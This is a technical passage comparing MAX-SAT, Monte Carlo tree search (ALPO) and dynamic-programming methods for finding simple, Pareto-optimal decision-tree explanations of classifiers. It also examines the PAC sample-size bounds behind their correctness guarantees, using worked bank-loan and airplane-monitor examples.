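Running time mostly grew faster than the number of samples. For the bank loan, 1.7 times as many samples doubled the median running time and made the longest run 3.4 times as long. The number of predicates is a poor predictor of running time, since the theorem prover has the most predicates and the shortest times. This is probably because its six predicates divide only two features, with three predicates for each, and sort all possible inputs into just 16 groups. The predicates for the bank loan form 48 groups and those for the airplane form 72. Every diagram must give all inputs in a group the same label, so the solver has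 less to decide when there are fewer groups.

To find out whether the large differences between runs came from their method or from the problem, Torfah and colleagues also ran MinDS, which learns sets of rules with a single weighted objective, at 15 values of the parameter that sets the penalty for size. For the airplane monitor, the median runs took 8 and 10 seconds and the longest took 364 and 758 seconds. For the bank loan, the medians were about 1 second and the longest runs took 26 and 52 seconds. Every run for the theorem prover finished in under a second.

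MinDS therefore has slow runs too, although it never restricts the simplicity score to an interval, so the intervals alone are unlikely to cause the slow runs. But MinDS also uses SAT-based search, so the experiment cannot show whether the slow runs come from the difficulty of the problem or from how such solvers work. It also doesn't show which tool is faster, since the two search for different kinds of model.

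### Optimal within a margin

In 2025, Joshi and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the 2021 paper, proposed a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. The user chooses a margin for correctness, δc, and one for simplicity, δe. An explanation with scores c and e is locally Pareto-optimal if no explanation in the class dominates it with correctness at most c + δc and simplicity at most e + δe. An explanation that improves on it by more than one of these margins may still dominate it.

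Every Pareto-optimal explanation is also locally Pareto-optimal, whatever the margins. If the margins are larger than the highest possible scores, the two notions are the same. With small margins they can differ a great deal, as the loan example shows. A diagram with a single test node matches 5, 6, 14 or 15 of the 20 samples, depending on its labels. One diagram that matches 6 denies everyone with a steady income and approves everyone else. This absurd diagram is locally Pareto-optimal with a margin of two samples, because no single-node diagram matches 7 or 8 samples and any diagram with more nodes is less simple. It is not Pareto-optimal, because a diagram that denies everybody is just as simple and matches 15.

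Local optimality is therefore of little use for a diagram picked at random, but it helps when a search has already found good candidates and the user wants to rule out small improvements. Joshi and colleagues built their tool ALPO on this idea. It first looks for good decision trees by Monte Carlo tree search and then checks each one with a SAT solver.

### How ALPO finds and checks trees

Monte Carlo tree search explores long sequences of choices by completing many of them at random and returning more often to the beginnings that led to good results. In ALPO, a sequence of choices builds a decision tree. It starts with one empty slot. Each step fills the first empty slot either with a label or with a predicate, and a predicate opens a new slot for each of its outcomes. The bank's rule takes seven steps, three for the tests and four for the labels:

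```
[ ]
A[ , ]
A[B[ , ], ]
A[B[C[ , ], ], ]
A[B[C[approve, deny], deny], deny]
```

The last line completes four slots at once to save space. One round of the search works as follows:

1. Starting from the empty slot, repeat steps that earlier rounds have tried. Prefer steps that could add most to the best trade-offs found so far, and make some allowance for steps with few trials.
2. Take one step that no earlier round has tried at this point.
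3. Fill the remaining slots at random until the tree is complete.
4. Calculate the tree's correctness and simplicity, and credit both scores to every step that led to it.

Unfinished trees get a reward of zero. To keep the number of choices manageable, the search considers only a few next steps at each point at first, and more as it returns there. It keeps a list of the complete trees that no other known tree dominates. It removes a tree from the list only when it finds one that dominates it, so the list can only improve, and a user can stop the search at any time and take the current list.

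After half of the permitted time, ALPO hands this list to the SAT solver Kissat. For each tree, the solver checks whether any permitted tree dominates it within the margins. If none does, the tree is locally Pareto-optimal, and ALPO marks it as verified. Otherwise, ALPO replaces it with the better tree the solver found, which goes through the same check. A tree whose check runs out of time stays in the result without a guarantee.

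The formula for this check reuses the hard clauses from 2021, including the match variables. It has no soft clauses, because the goal is to find any better tree, not the best one. But it has to constrain correctness as well as simplicity, which requires summing over all samples, a step that ExplorePOI avoids.

### ALPO against Synplicate

Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with Synplicate, the MAX-SAT tool from 2021, which they changed slightly to return trees. Both had 20 minutes per classifier on a computer with 32 GB of memory, and trees could have up to five test nodes. The main comparison covers the airplane monitor and three small neural networks trained on public data sets, each with four hidden layers of seven neurons. The third column gives the number of groups into which the predicates can sort the inputs, calculated by multiplying the numbers of outcomes of all predicates.

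| Classifier | Predicates | Groups | Synplicate | ALPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane monitor | 3 | 72 | all best trade-offs | most of them |
| Balance Scale | 4 | 81 | all best trade-offs | most of them |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | 1,728 | nothing | at least four trees, two verified |
| Yeast | 8 | 6,561 | nothing | at least four trees, two verified |

Joshi and colleagues attribute Synplicate's failure on Car Evaluation and Yeast to the number of features, since more features allow more possible trees. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in 2021 the theorem prover also had six predicates and allowed seven nodes, yet took about a second per run. The number of groups fits both sets of results better than the number of features does.

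ALPO's trees can be compared with the true optima on the two classifiers that Synplicate finished. There are 12 best trade-offs in total, and the tree search found 8 of them without the SAT solver. For the airplane monitor, all but one of its trees were Pareto-optimal. The exception had a correctness of 0.916, and the SAT solver replaced it with an equally simple tree at 0.918, a difference of about one sample. So on this classifier, the tree search returned good trees but missed some trade-offs. A user cannot notice such gaps, since ALPO does not claim that its list is complete.

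With only five minutes, Synplicate still returned trees for the airplane monitor, but it returned just one for Balance Scale and again none for Car Evaluation or Yeast. ALPO still verified some trees, though fewer than before. Results were similar for fourteen other classifiers, several of them artificial.

"Verified" here depends on a correctness margin of ten samples in each case, or about 0.02, and a simplicity margin of five points. For Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast, all predicates have the same weight, and a tree with m test nodes scores 20 − m. The possible scores run from 15 to 19, so the simplicity margin covers all of them. A tree can therefore beat a verified Yeast tree only if it is no larger and matches at least eleven more samples. This guarantee is stronger than the definition alone suggests, but the absurd loan diagram shows that such a tree may exist.

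### Whether MAX-SAT had a fair chance

Synplicate has no result for Car Evaluation because its first run, over the whole range of simplicity, did not finish in 20 minutes. This limits the 2021 tool for anyone who needs a proven optimum as the initial explanation. It is much weaker evidence about whether weighted MAX-SAT can supply usable first candidates.

This is because the solver, RC2, uses a core-guided search, which produces no diagram until its last step. A solver that improves a known solution would have had its first tree after one successful SAT run and could have spent the rest of the 20 minutes looking for better ones. Joshi and colleagues write that their method can be stopped at any point, unlike earlier approaches based on MAX-SAT. This contrast holds for Synplicate but not for MAX-SAT in general.

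An early-stopping MAX-SAT solver would have been a fairer comparison, but Joshi and colleagues did not test one. It is hard to say which method would do better. Every candidate in the tree search is a valid tree, and scoring it takes one pass through the samples. The tree search also collects a range of trade-offs in a single run, whereas an early-stopping solver tries to optimize one weighted total. However, the solver learns a clause from every failed attempt and can rule out large numbers of trees at once, while the tree search gathers only statistics. The two methods could be compared on the 352 explanation problems that Torfah and colleagues submitted to the MaxSAT Evaluation.

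ALPO's results also show that the formula is not too large for a SAT solver. Using largely the same hard clauses, Kissat proved within ten minutes that two Car Evaluation trees and two Yeast trees had no slightly better neighbour. Proving that a tree is the best of all is much harder.

### Algorithms made only for trees

Many researchers who look for optimal decision trees no longer use general-purpose solvers. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) report in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* that methods based on SAT, integer programming and constraint programming scale poorly to large data sets, and that dynamic programming combined with branch-and-bound scales much better.

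Dynamic programming uses a property that trees have and diagrams lack. Once a tree has split the samples by a test, the best way to continue on one side does not depend on what happens on the other. For a set of samples D and a depth limit d, the lowest possible number of errors is therefore:

```
errors(D, 0) = samples in D that do not have D's most common label
errors(D, d) = minimum over all tests of
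               errors(D_yes, d − 1) + errors(D_no, d − 1)
```

In the loan example, suppose the root tests for a steady income (A). The bank denied all nine applicants who fail this test, so that side has no errors at any depth. Of the eleven who pass, the bank approved five and denied six. With no further test, the best label for them is "deny", which gives five errors. A second test, on missed payments (B), reduces the errors to three, and a third test, on debt (C), reduces them to zero. Trees of depth one, two and three therefore have five, three and zero errors, the same optima that the MAX-SAT solver found.

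The algorithm is fast for two reasons. It stores the result for every group of samples it has solved, so it solves each group only once. For example, the eight applicants who pass both A and B form the same group whether the tree tests A or B first. The algorithm also abandons a test as soon as one side alone has as many errors as the best complete tree found so far.

For numeric features, the algorithm can also skip some cut-offs. Moving a cut-off past one sample switches only that sample to the other side, so the total number of errors can fall by at most one. If a cut-off leads to a tree with ten more errors than the best one found so far, the algorithm can skip every cut-off within ten samples of that cut-off.

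The most extensive measurements come from van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*. They used STreeD, a dynamic programming algorithm, with at most 4 GB of memory. On artificial data with yes/no features, the time to find an optimal tree was of this order:

| Features | Samples | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | seconds | seconds |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | seconds | minutes |
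| 300 | 1,000 | seconds | minutes |
| 300 | 100,000 | minutes | over two hours |

A tree of depth four has up to 15 tests. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, finding one diagram of at most seven nodes for 608 samples could take 22 minutes. The airplane predicates give only 13 yes/no features, one for each outcome, so a dedicated algorithm would probably find the best tree over them in seconds. That tree would use yes/no tests, though, while a diagram can have up to six branches per node. Neither Torfah and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues ran such an algorithm on their classifiers, so there is no direct comparison.

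A limit on depth does not by itself produce a small tree. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compares three algorithms on the game of tic-tac-toe, each with a tree of 16 leaves. BinOCT reached 82.4% accuracy, DL8.5 reached 86.9%, and GOSDT, the paper's own algorithm, reached 90.9%. BinOCT's tree repeats some of its earlier tests, which creates leaves that no sample can reach. GOSDT avoids this by penalizing every leaf.

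A penalty on tree size has the same problem that led to the missed two-node loan diagram, because it combines size and errors into one weighted total. STreeD can instead limit the number of test nodes directly. With limits of one, two and three nodes, it would return trees that match 15, 17 and 20 loan samples, which covers every trade-off between size and errors.

Some newer algorithms give up the proof of optimality to save time. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) searches thoroughly near the root and relies on greedy trees further down. On a bicycle rental data set, it took about 10 seconds to get results similar in quality to those GOSDT got in about 1,000. Explanations are often very small trees, though, and for those the advantage disappears because all the methods take about a second.

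### Exact tree searches that stop early

Dedicated algorithms can fail in the same way as Synplicate. Kiossou and colleagues studied ConTree, an exact algorithm that chooses its own cut-offs for numeric features. ConTree fully optimizes the left side of each split before it starts on the right side. If the user stops it early, the best tree found so far is often lopsided and inaccurate.

They gave ConTree ten minutes on each of 16 data sets and compared it with C4.5, a greedy method that builds a single tree almost instantly. With trees of depth six, ConTree was less accurate than C4.5 on new data for 11 data sets and more accurate for 3. On a data set of dried beans, it reached 58.2% against 89.7% for C4.5. A user who had chosen ConTree because it is an exact method would have received a poor tree with no guarantee that it was optimal.

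To remedy this, Kiossou and colleagues change the order of the search. Their version, CA-ConTree, starts with the choices a greedy method would make. It then tries trees that depart from the greedy choice of feature or cut-off in one place, then in two, and so on, until it has covered every tree. On the beans, this gave 90.8%. Across all 16 data sets, CA-ConTree was more accurate than C4.5 on nine and less accurate on six, mostly by small amounts.

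They also measured how far each method's current tree was from the best known one, averaged over the ten minutes. A score of 0 would mean having the best known tree from the start, and 100 would mean never having a tree. At depth five, CA-ConTree averaged 24.8, C4.5 50.2 and ConTree 79.8. CA-ConTree still finds the optimal tree and proves it optimal if it has enough time, but ConTree is better for proving optimality on shallow trees. An early-stopping MAX-SAT solver makes a similar trade-off between finding a good solution early and proving it optimal.

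### How much a greedy tree loses

Greedy learning takes little longer than sorting the data, so a user can always have a greedy tree as a first candidate. Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with CART, a widely used greedy method, on 109 public data sets. When both had the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

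The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants good predictions, but a tree five times as large may be useless as an explanation. These figures all measure agreement with true labels, though, and the results could differ for fidelity to a classifier.

A test on artificial data comes closer to the task of explaining a classifier. Van der Linden and colleagues labelled inputs with a hidden tree of eight leaves. The labels had no noise and the supply was unlimited, much as when one can query a deterministic classifier at will. With more than 1,000 samples, both methods reproduced the hidden tree's labels perfectly, but CART needed 11 leaves. With a depth limit of four, one more than the hidden tree's depth, CART's accuracy levelled off at 98% as the number of samples grew.

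The three extra leaves matter more in an explanation than in a predictor, because they contain tests that the hidden tree never makes. A reader would take these tests for part of the classifier's policy. CART added more of these false tests as the number of features grew, but the optimal trees did not.

The result was less clear when the hidden rule compared a weighted sum of features with a threshold. In that case, unlimited CART was more accurate than the optimal trees, but its trees were much larger. A neural network may well follow rules of this kind, so a small explanation can have low correctness even if a solver has proved it optimal.

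Greedy methods also cannot optimise correctness directly and need a substitute such as Gini impurity. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees do worse on new data when they are optimised for Gini impurity instead of accuracy. The substitute is useful here only because greedy search doesn't look ahead.

### What each method can express

For plain decision trees, then, it is hard to justify using weighted MAX-SAT for its speed. Preferences between predicates do not require it either. If a node on clouds has a penalty of 4 points and a node on time has a penalty of 1, the penalties add up over the branches, so dynamic programming can handle them.

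The main reason to use MAX-SAT is that it can handle explanations whose parts depend on one another. The rule "approve anyone who passes two of the three tests" fits into a diagram with four nodes because two branches share a test. Dynamic programming treats the branches separately and would count the shared test twice. It also has difficulty with conditions on the whole explanation. Suppose the bank wants a diagram that uses at most two different features, or one that never relies on both age and income. MAX-SAT can express either condition with a few more hard clauses. In dynamic programming, the best left branch now depends on which features the right branch uses, so the algorithm has to keep several candidates for each group of samples. To find rules or decision sets instead of diagrams, dynamic programming would have to be replaced with a new algorithm, while a MAX-SAT solver would need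 only a new set of clauses.

Monte Carlo tree search allows a wider choice of scores. It runs each finished tree on the samples, so it can use any correctness measure that a program can calculate, including precision and the F1 score, which fixed weights on the match variables cannot express. The simplicity score could be a statistical model's prediction of how well people understand a tree. The later SAT check still needs a formula for both scores, so a user with an unusual score may not get verified trees.

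A greedy learner can query the classifier while it builds the tree. When few samples reach a branch, it can request more that reach that branch before it chooses the next test. The MAX-SAT encoding, like STreeD, needs all samples before the search begins.

Users can combine these methods. ALPO's check accepts a tree from any source, so a user can give the SAT solver a greedy tree built in less than a second, and the solver either returns a slightly better tree or confirms that none exists. The greedy tree's score also gives a MAX-SAT solver an initial upper limit on the total weight of unsatisfied soft clauses. For future work, Joshi and colleagues propose using the SAT solver's improved trees to guide the tree search.

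## What the samples guarantee about the classifier

A solver that runs to completion proves that no permitted explanation has a greater total weight on the samples than the one it returns. The proof does not cover the other inputs that the classifier labels. The auditor's three-node diagram matches the bank's decisions on all 20 sampled loan applications, but it could differ on the next 20.

An explanation's overall correctness is the probability that it gives the classifier's label for a newly drawn input. Its correctness on the samples usually overestimates this probability, because the solver picks the best of a huge number of candidates, and some of them score well by luck.

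The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, tells a user how many samples keep this luck within limits. The user chooses an error margin e (no longer the simplicity score) and a chance of failure d, which is the probability of drawing such unrepresentative samples that the guarantee doesn't hold. If |E| is the number of explanations in the class, Torfah and colleagues give two sample sizes that are large enough:

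```
if some explanation matches the classifier exactly:   ln(|E|/d) / e
if none needs to:                                     2 ln(2|E|/d) / e²
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the user rounds the result up.

### The bound for an exact match

To derive the first bound, suppose that a diagram disagrees with the classifier on more than a share e of all inputs. The chance that it agrees with the classifier on all m independent samples is less than (1 − e)^m, which is less than exp(−em). The chance that at least one such diagram in the class agrees with the classifier on all m samples is therefore at most |E| × exp(−em). Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the bound.

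In the loan example, three yes/no tests sort applicants into eight groups, so with two labels there are at most 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Diagrams that always give the same labels count as one, because they make the same errors on any sample. With e = d = 0.05, the bound requires 171 applications, but the auditor has only 20. Even if these were random, they would show with 95% confidence only that a diagram with no errors on them disagrees with the bank on at most 43% of applicants.

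The first bound applies only to explanations that make no errors on the samples. A diagram with a correctness of 0.90 on 333 samples disagrees with the classifier on about 33 of them, so the bound puts no limit on its overall error. Even if some diagram in the class matches the classifier exactly, the simpler diagrams that a reader may prefer usually make errors, so the bound covers at best the most correct diagrams among the trade-offs.

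### The bound without an exact match

The second bound limits how far the measured correctness of any explanation can be from its overall correctness. For one explanation fixed in advance, the probability that the two differ by more than e/2 is at most 2 exp(−me²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying this by |E| bounds the probability that they differ by more than e/2 for at least one explanation in the class, and setting the result equal to d gives the second bound.

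If every explanation's correctness on the samples is within e/2 of its overall correctness, then the explanation that is most correct on the samples is at most e less correct overall than the best one. Measuring on the samples can overestimate the chosen explanation's correctness by at most e/2 and underestimate the best one's by at most e/2, and the chosen explanation is at least as correct on the samples as the best one.

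The same reasoning applies at every level of simplicity. A Pareto-optimal diagram is the most correct on the samples among all diagrams that are at least as simple. With enough samples for the second bound, none of these diagrams exceeds its correctness over all inputs by more than e. Another diagram may still dominate it over all inputs, but if the two are equally simple, the other is at most e more correct.

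This wider guarantee needs many more samples. A single disagreement rules out an exact match, but distinguishing a correctness of 0.90 from 0.95 requires counting many disagreements. Halving e doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

Both bounds also depend on how correctness is defined. In the published version of their paper, Torfah and colleagues require the correctness on a set of samples to be the average of the correctness on each sample. The share of matching samples meets this condition, but precision and the F1 score do not.

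### The published sample sizes

Torfah and colleagues assumed an exact match and set d to 0.05. They report the sample sizes but not |E|, which follows from solving the first bound for it:

| Classifier | e | Samples | Implied number of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane monitor | 0.05 | 333 | 850,000 |
| Airplane monitor | 0.03 | 555 | 850,000 |
| Bank loan | 0.05 | 365 | 4.2 million |
| Bank loan | 0.03 | 608 | 4.2 million |
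| Theorem prover | 0.05 | 338 | 1.1 million |
| Theorem prover | 0.03 | 703 | 72 million |

The two rows agree for the airplane and the bank loan, but not for the theorem prover. With 1.1 million explanations and e = 0.03, the formula gives about 563 samples, not 703. The published version also has 703. That number would fit a margin of 0.024 or a much larger class. The extra samples can only strengthen the guarantee.

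The figure of 850,000 for the airplane is harder to accept, because diagrams with seven nodes can express far more than that. For example, a diagram can first test the clouds and send each of the six outcomes to a separate node, which tests either the time or the position. A node on time can label its three outcomes in 8 ways, and a node on position can label its four outcomes in 16. Both counts include the two labelings that give every input the same label, so each node has 22 different possibilities. The six nodes together give 22⁶, or about 113 million, diagrams, and no two of them agree on all inputs.

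With 113 million explanations, the first bound requires 431 samples instead of 333. The increase is modest because the number of samples depends on |E| only through its logarithm. The airplane predicates sort inputs into 72 groups, so there are at most 2⁷² different explanations, whatever the number of nodes. This means 1,059 samples are always enough for the first bound.

By the same reasoning, the samples for the theorem prover were more than enough under the assumption of an exact match. Its predicates form 16 groups, which allow at most 65,536 explanations. The first bound requires at most 282 samples for e = 0.05 and 470 for e = 0.03. Torfah and colleagues used 338 and 703, respectively.

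Without the assumption of an exact match, the airplane classifier needs about 13,900 samples at e = d = 0.05, even with the published 850,000 explanations. That is about 42 times the 333 used. Torfah and colleagues warn that larger sample sets make the method harder to scale. Merging equivalent samples would avoid this problem for the airplane, because at most 144 inputs would remain. A user could therefore draw 42,900 samples, enough to satisfy the second bound for all 2⁷² possible explanations, and still have a smaller formula than the one for 333 separate samples. Merging helps less for a classifier such as Yeast, whose predicates form 6,561 groups.

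### Whether any explanation matches exactly

The assumption of an exact match is doubtful for the airplane. The monitor is a tree with more than 800 nodes, and the diagrams have at most seven. This difference in size doesn't rule out a match, because a large tree can compute a simple function. But 800 nodes are far more than a tree would need to tell 72 groups apart, so the monitor probably also distinguishes between inputs within a group. If so, no diagram over these predicates can match it exactly, however many nodes the user allows.

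The measured correctness is stronger evidence. A diagram that matches the classifier exactly would agree with every sample. Of the three published airplane diagrams, Torfah and colleagues recommend the one with a correctness of 0.94 to users who care about accuracy but not size. If that is the most correct diagram in the class, no exact match exists, and the first bound does not apply to any of the three.

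A user can test the assumption before running the solver by calculating the ceiling that the predicates place on correctness. If the ceiling is below 1, no permitted explanation can match the classifier exactly. The bank loan network would fail this test if it learned to treat applicants aged 30 and over differently, because the age predicate has no cut-off there. Passing the test doesn't prove that an exact match exists, since inputs with the same predicate outcomes but different labels may be missing from the samples.

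When the assumption fails, the second bound still applies, and with 333 samples, 850,000 explanations and d = 0.05, it puts every measured correctness within 0.16 of the overall correctness. The middle diagram, measured at 0.90, could be as low as 0.74 overall, and the simplest, measured at 0.61, could be as high as 0.77. These limits allow for the worst case. For a diagram chosen before the samples were drawn, the measured correctness would typically be off by only about 0.02.

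Smaller classes of explanations have tighter limits. Only 84 different airplane explanations use a single test, and if the user had restricted the search to these in advance, 333 samples would determine the correctness of each to within 0.11. Structural risk minimisation, which Torfah and colleagues compare with their own method, uses this fact by adding a complexity penalty to the sample error. The penalty protects against explanations that score well on the samples by chance, while the simplicity score represents what a user finds readable.

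### The wider margin of 2025

Joshi and colleagues no longer assumed an exact match. They set e to 0.25 and d to 0.1 to keep the number of samples manageable. Their correctness margin for the airplane is 0.023, which equals ten samples, so they must have used about 435.

This choice is more defensible than the earlier assumption, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Under the second bound, each tree's measured correctness is within 0.125 of its overall correctness, so the most correct tree on the samples may be up to 0.25 less correct overall than the best tree. Many of the trees compared differ by much less. For example, the SAT solver improved an airplane tree from 0.916 to 0.918, which is far too small a gain to show that the new tree is better for the classifier as a whole.

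The number of trees is again a problem. Solving the second bound for |E| gives about 40,000 trees. But there are 9.6 million five-node trees that test the clouds first and then apply a second test on four of the six branches, and these alone limit the margin that 435 samples can support to about 0.30 at best.

The SAT solver's proof that a tree is locally Pareto-optimal concerns only the samples, so it does not depend on statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty matters when a user applies the result to other inputs.

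### Where the inputs come from

Both bounds assume that the user draws the samples independently from one distribution, and both apply to overall correctness on that distribution. Torfah and colleagues draw random inputs from the classifier's input space, and these may differ greatly from the inputs the classifier receives in use. For example, a bank may rarely see the combinations of age, income and credit score that a random generator often produces.

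The correctness of the two-node loan diagram depends strongly on the distribution of applicants. The diagram misclassifies only applicants who pass A and B but have too much debt. These applicants make up 3 of the auditor's 20 samples, so its correctness on the samples is 0.85. If applicants passed each test with probability 1/2, independently of the other tests, this group would make up one eighth of all applicants, and the correctness would be 0.875. At a bank where the group makes up 40% of applicants, it would be 0.60.

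The distribution can also change which explanations are Pareto-optimal. With equal probabilities, the bank approves one applicant in eight, so a single node that denies everybody also has a correctness of 0.875. This node is simpler than the two-node diagram and therefore dominates it. On the auditor's samples, both diagrams are Pareto-optimal.

A user who knows roughly how the two distributions differ can still bound the error. If no input is more than r times as common in use as it was in sampling, the share of disagreements in use is at most r times the share under the sampling distribution. If r is 4, an error of 0.05 can grow to at most 0.20. There is no such bound for inputs that can occur in use but never in sampling.

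Sampling from a record of real inputs is usually better for an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats its customers. Random inputs may be more useful for finding strange behaviour in rare situations. An auditor can learn more about a suspected cut-off by sending extra applications with debts close to it, but those samples no longer meet the conditions of the bounds.

### Testing the explanation on fresh samples

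The second bound needs many samples because it covers every explanation that the solver might return. Once the search is over, the user can draw new samples from the intended distribution and test only the explanations that the solver did return. For one explanation, the number of fresh samples needed to measure its correctness to within t is

ln(2/d) / (2t²)

With t = d = 0.05, this gives 738 samples. Measuring all 850,000 airplane explanations to within 0.05 at once would take about 3,470. Testing all seven Pareto-optimal airplane diagrams takes 1,127 fresh samples, because the 2 in the sample-size formula becomes 2 × 7. None of these samples enters the MAX-SAT formula, so they require only classifier queries and a pass through each diagram.

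Fewer fresh samples are enough if the diagram makes no errors on them. If the auditor sends 60 new random applications to the bank and the three-node diagram predicts every answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the diagram disagrees with the bank on less than 5% of such applications. The first bound required 171 samples for the same guarantee because it had to allow for all 256 possible explanations.

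Comparing two diagrams can take even fewer queries. When there are only two labels and the diagrams disagree on an input, exactly one diagram matches the classifier. The user can therefore run both diagrams on a large set of new inputs and query the classifier only where they disagree.

The fresh samples must play no part in choosing the explanation. If the user changes a predicate after seeing the test results and runs the search again, the next test needs new samples. A user who reads the test results for all seven diagrams and then picks one should use the formula for seven diagrams.

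The solver's proof of optimality can help show whether the search missed a much better explanation, which a fresh test doesn't show. Suppose the user decides in advance to accept only diagrams with a simplicity score of at least 0.89, and the solver proves that none of them has a correctness above 0.90 on the 333 samples. Which of these diagrams has the highest overall correctness depends on the classifier and the distribution, not on the samples, so the limit for a single explanation applies to that diagram. With 95% confidence, its overall correctness is at most 0.07 higher than its measured correctness, and therefore at most 0.97.

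This limit doesn't depend on the number of explanations. If the returned diagram scores 0.89 on a large fresh test, no permitted diagram of the required simplicity is likely to be better by much more than 0.08. A greedy tree with the same test score gives no such limit, because nobody has proved how well the other trees do on the samples.
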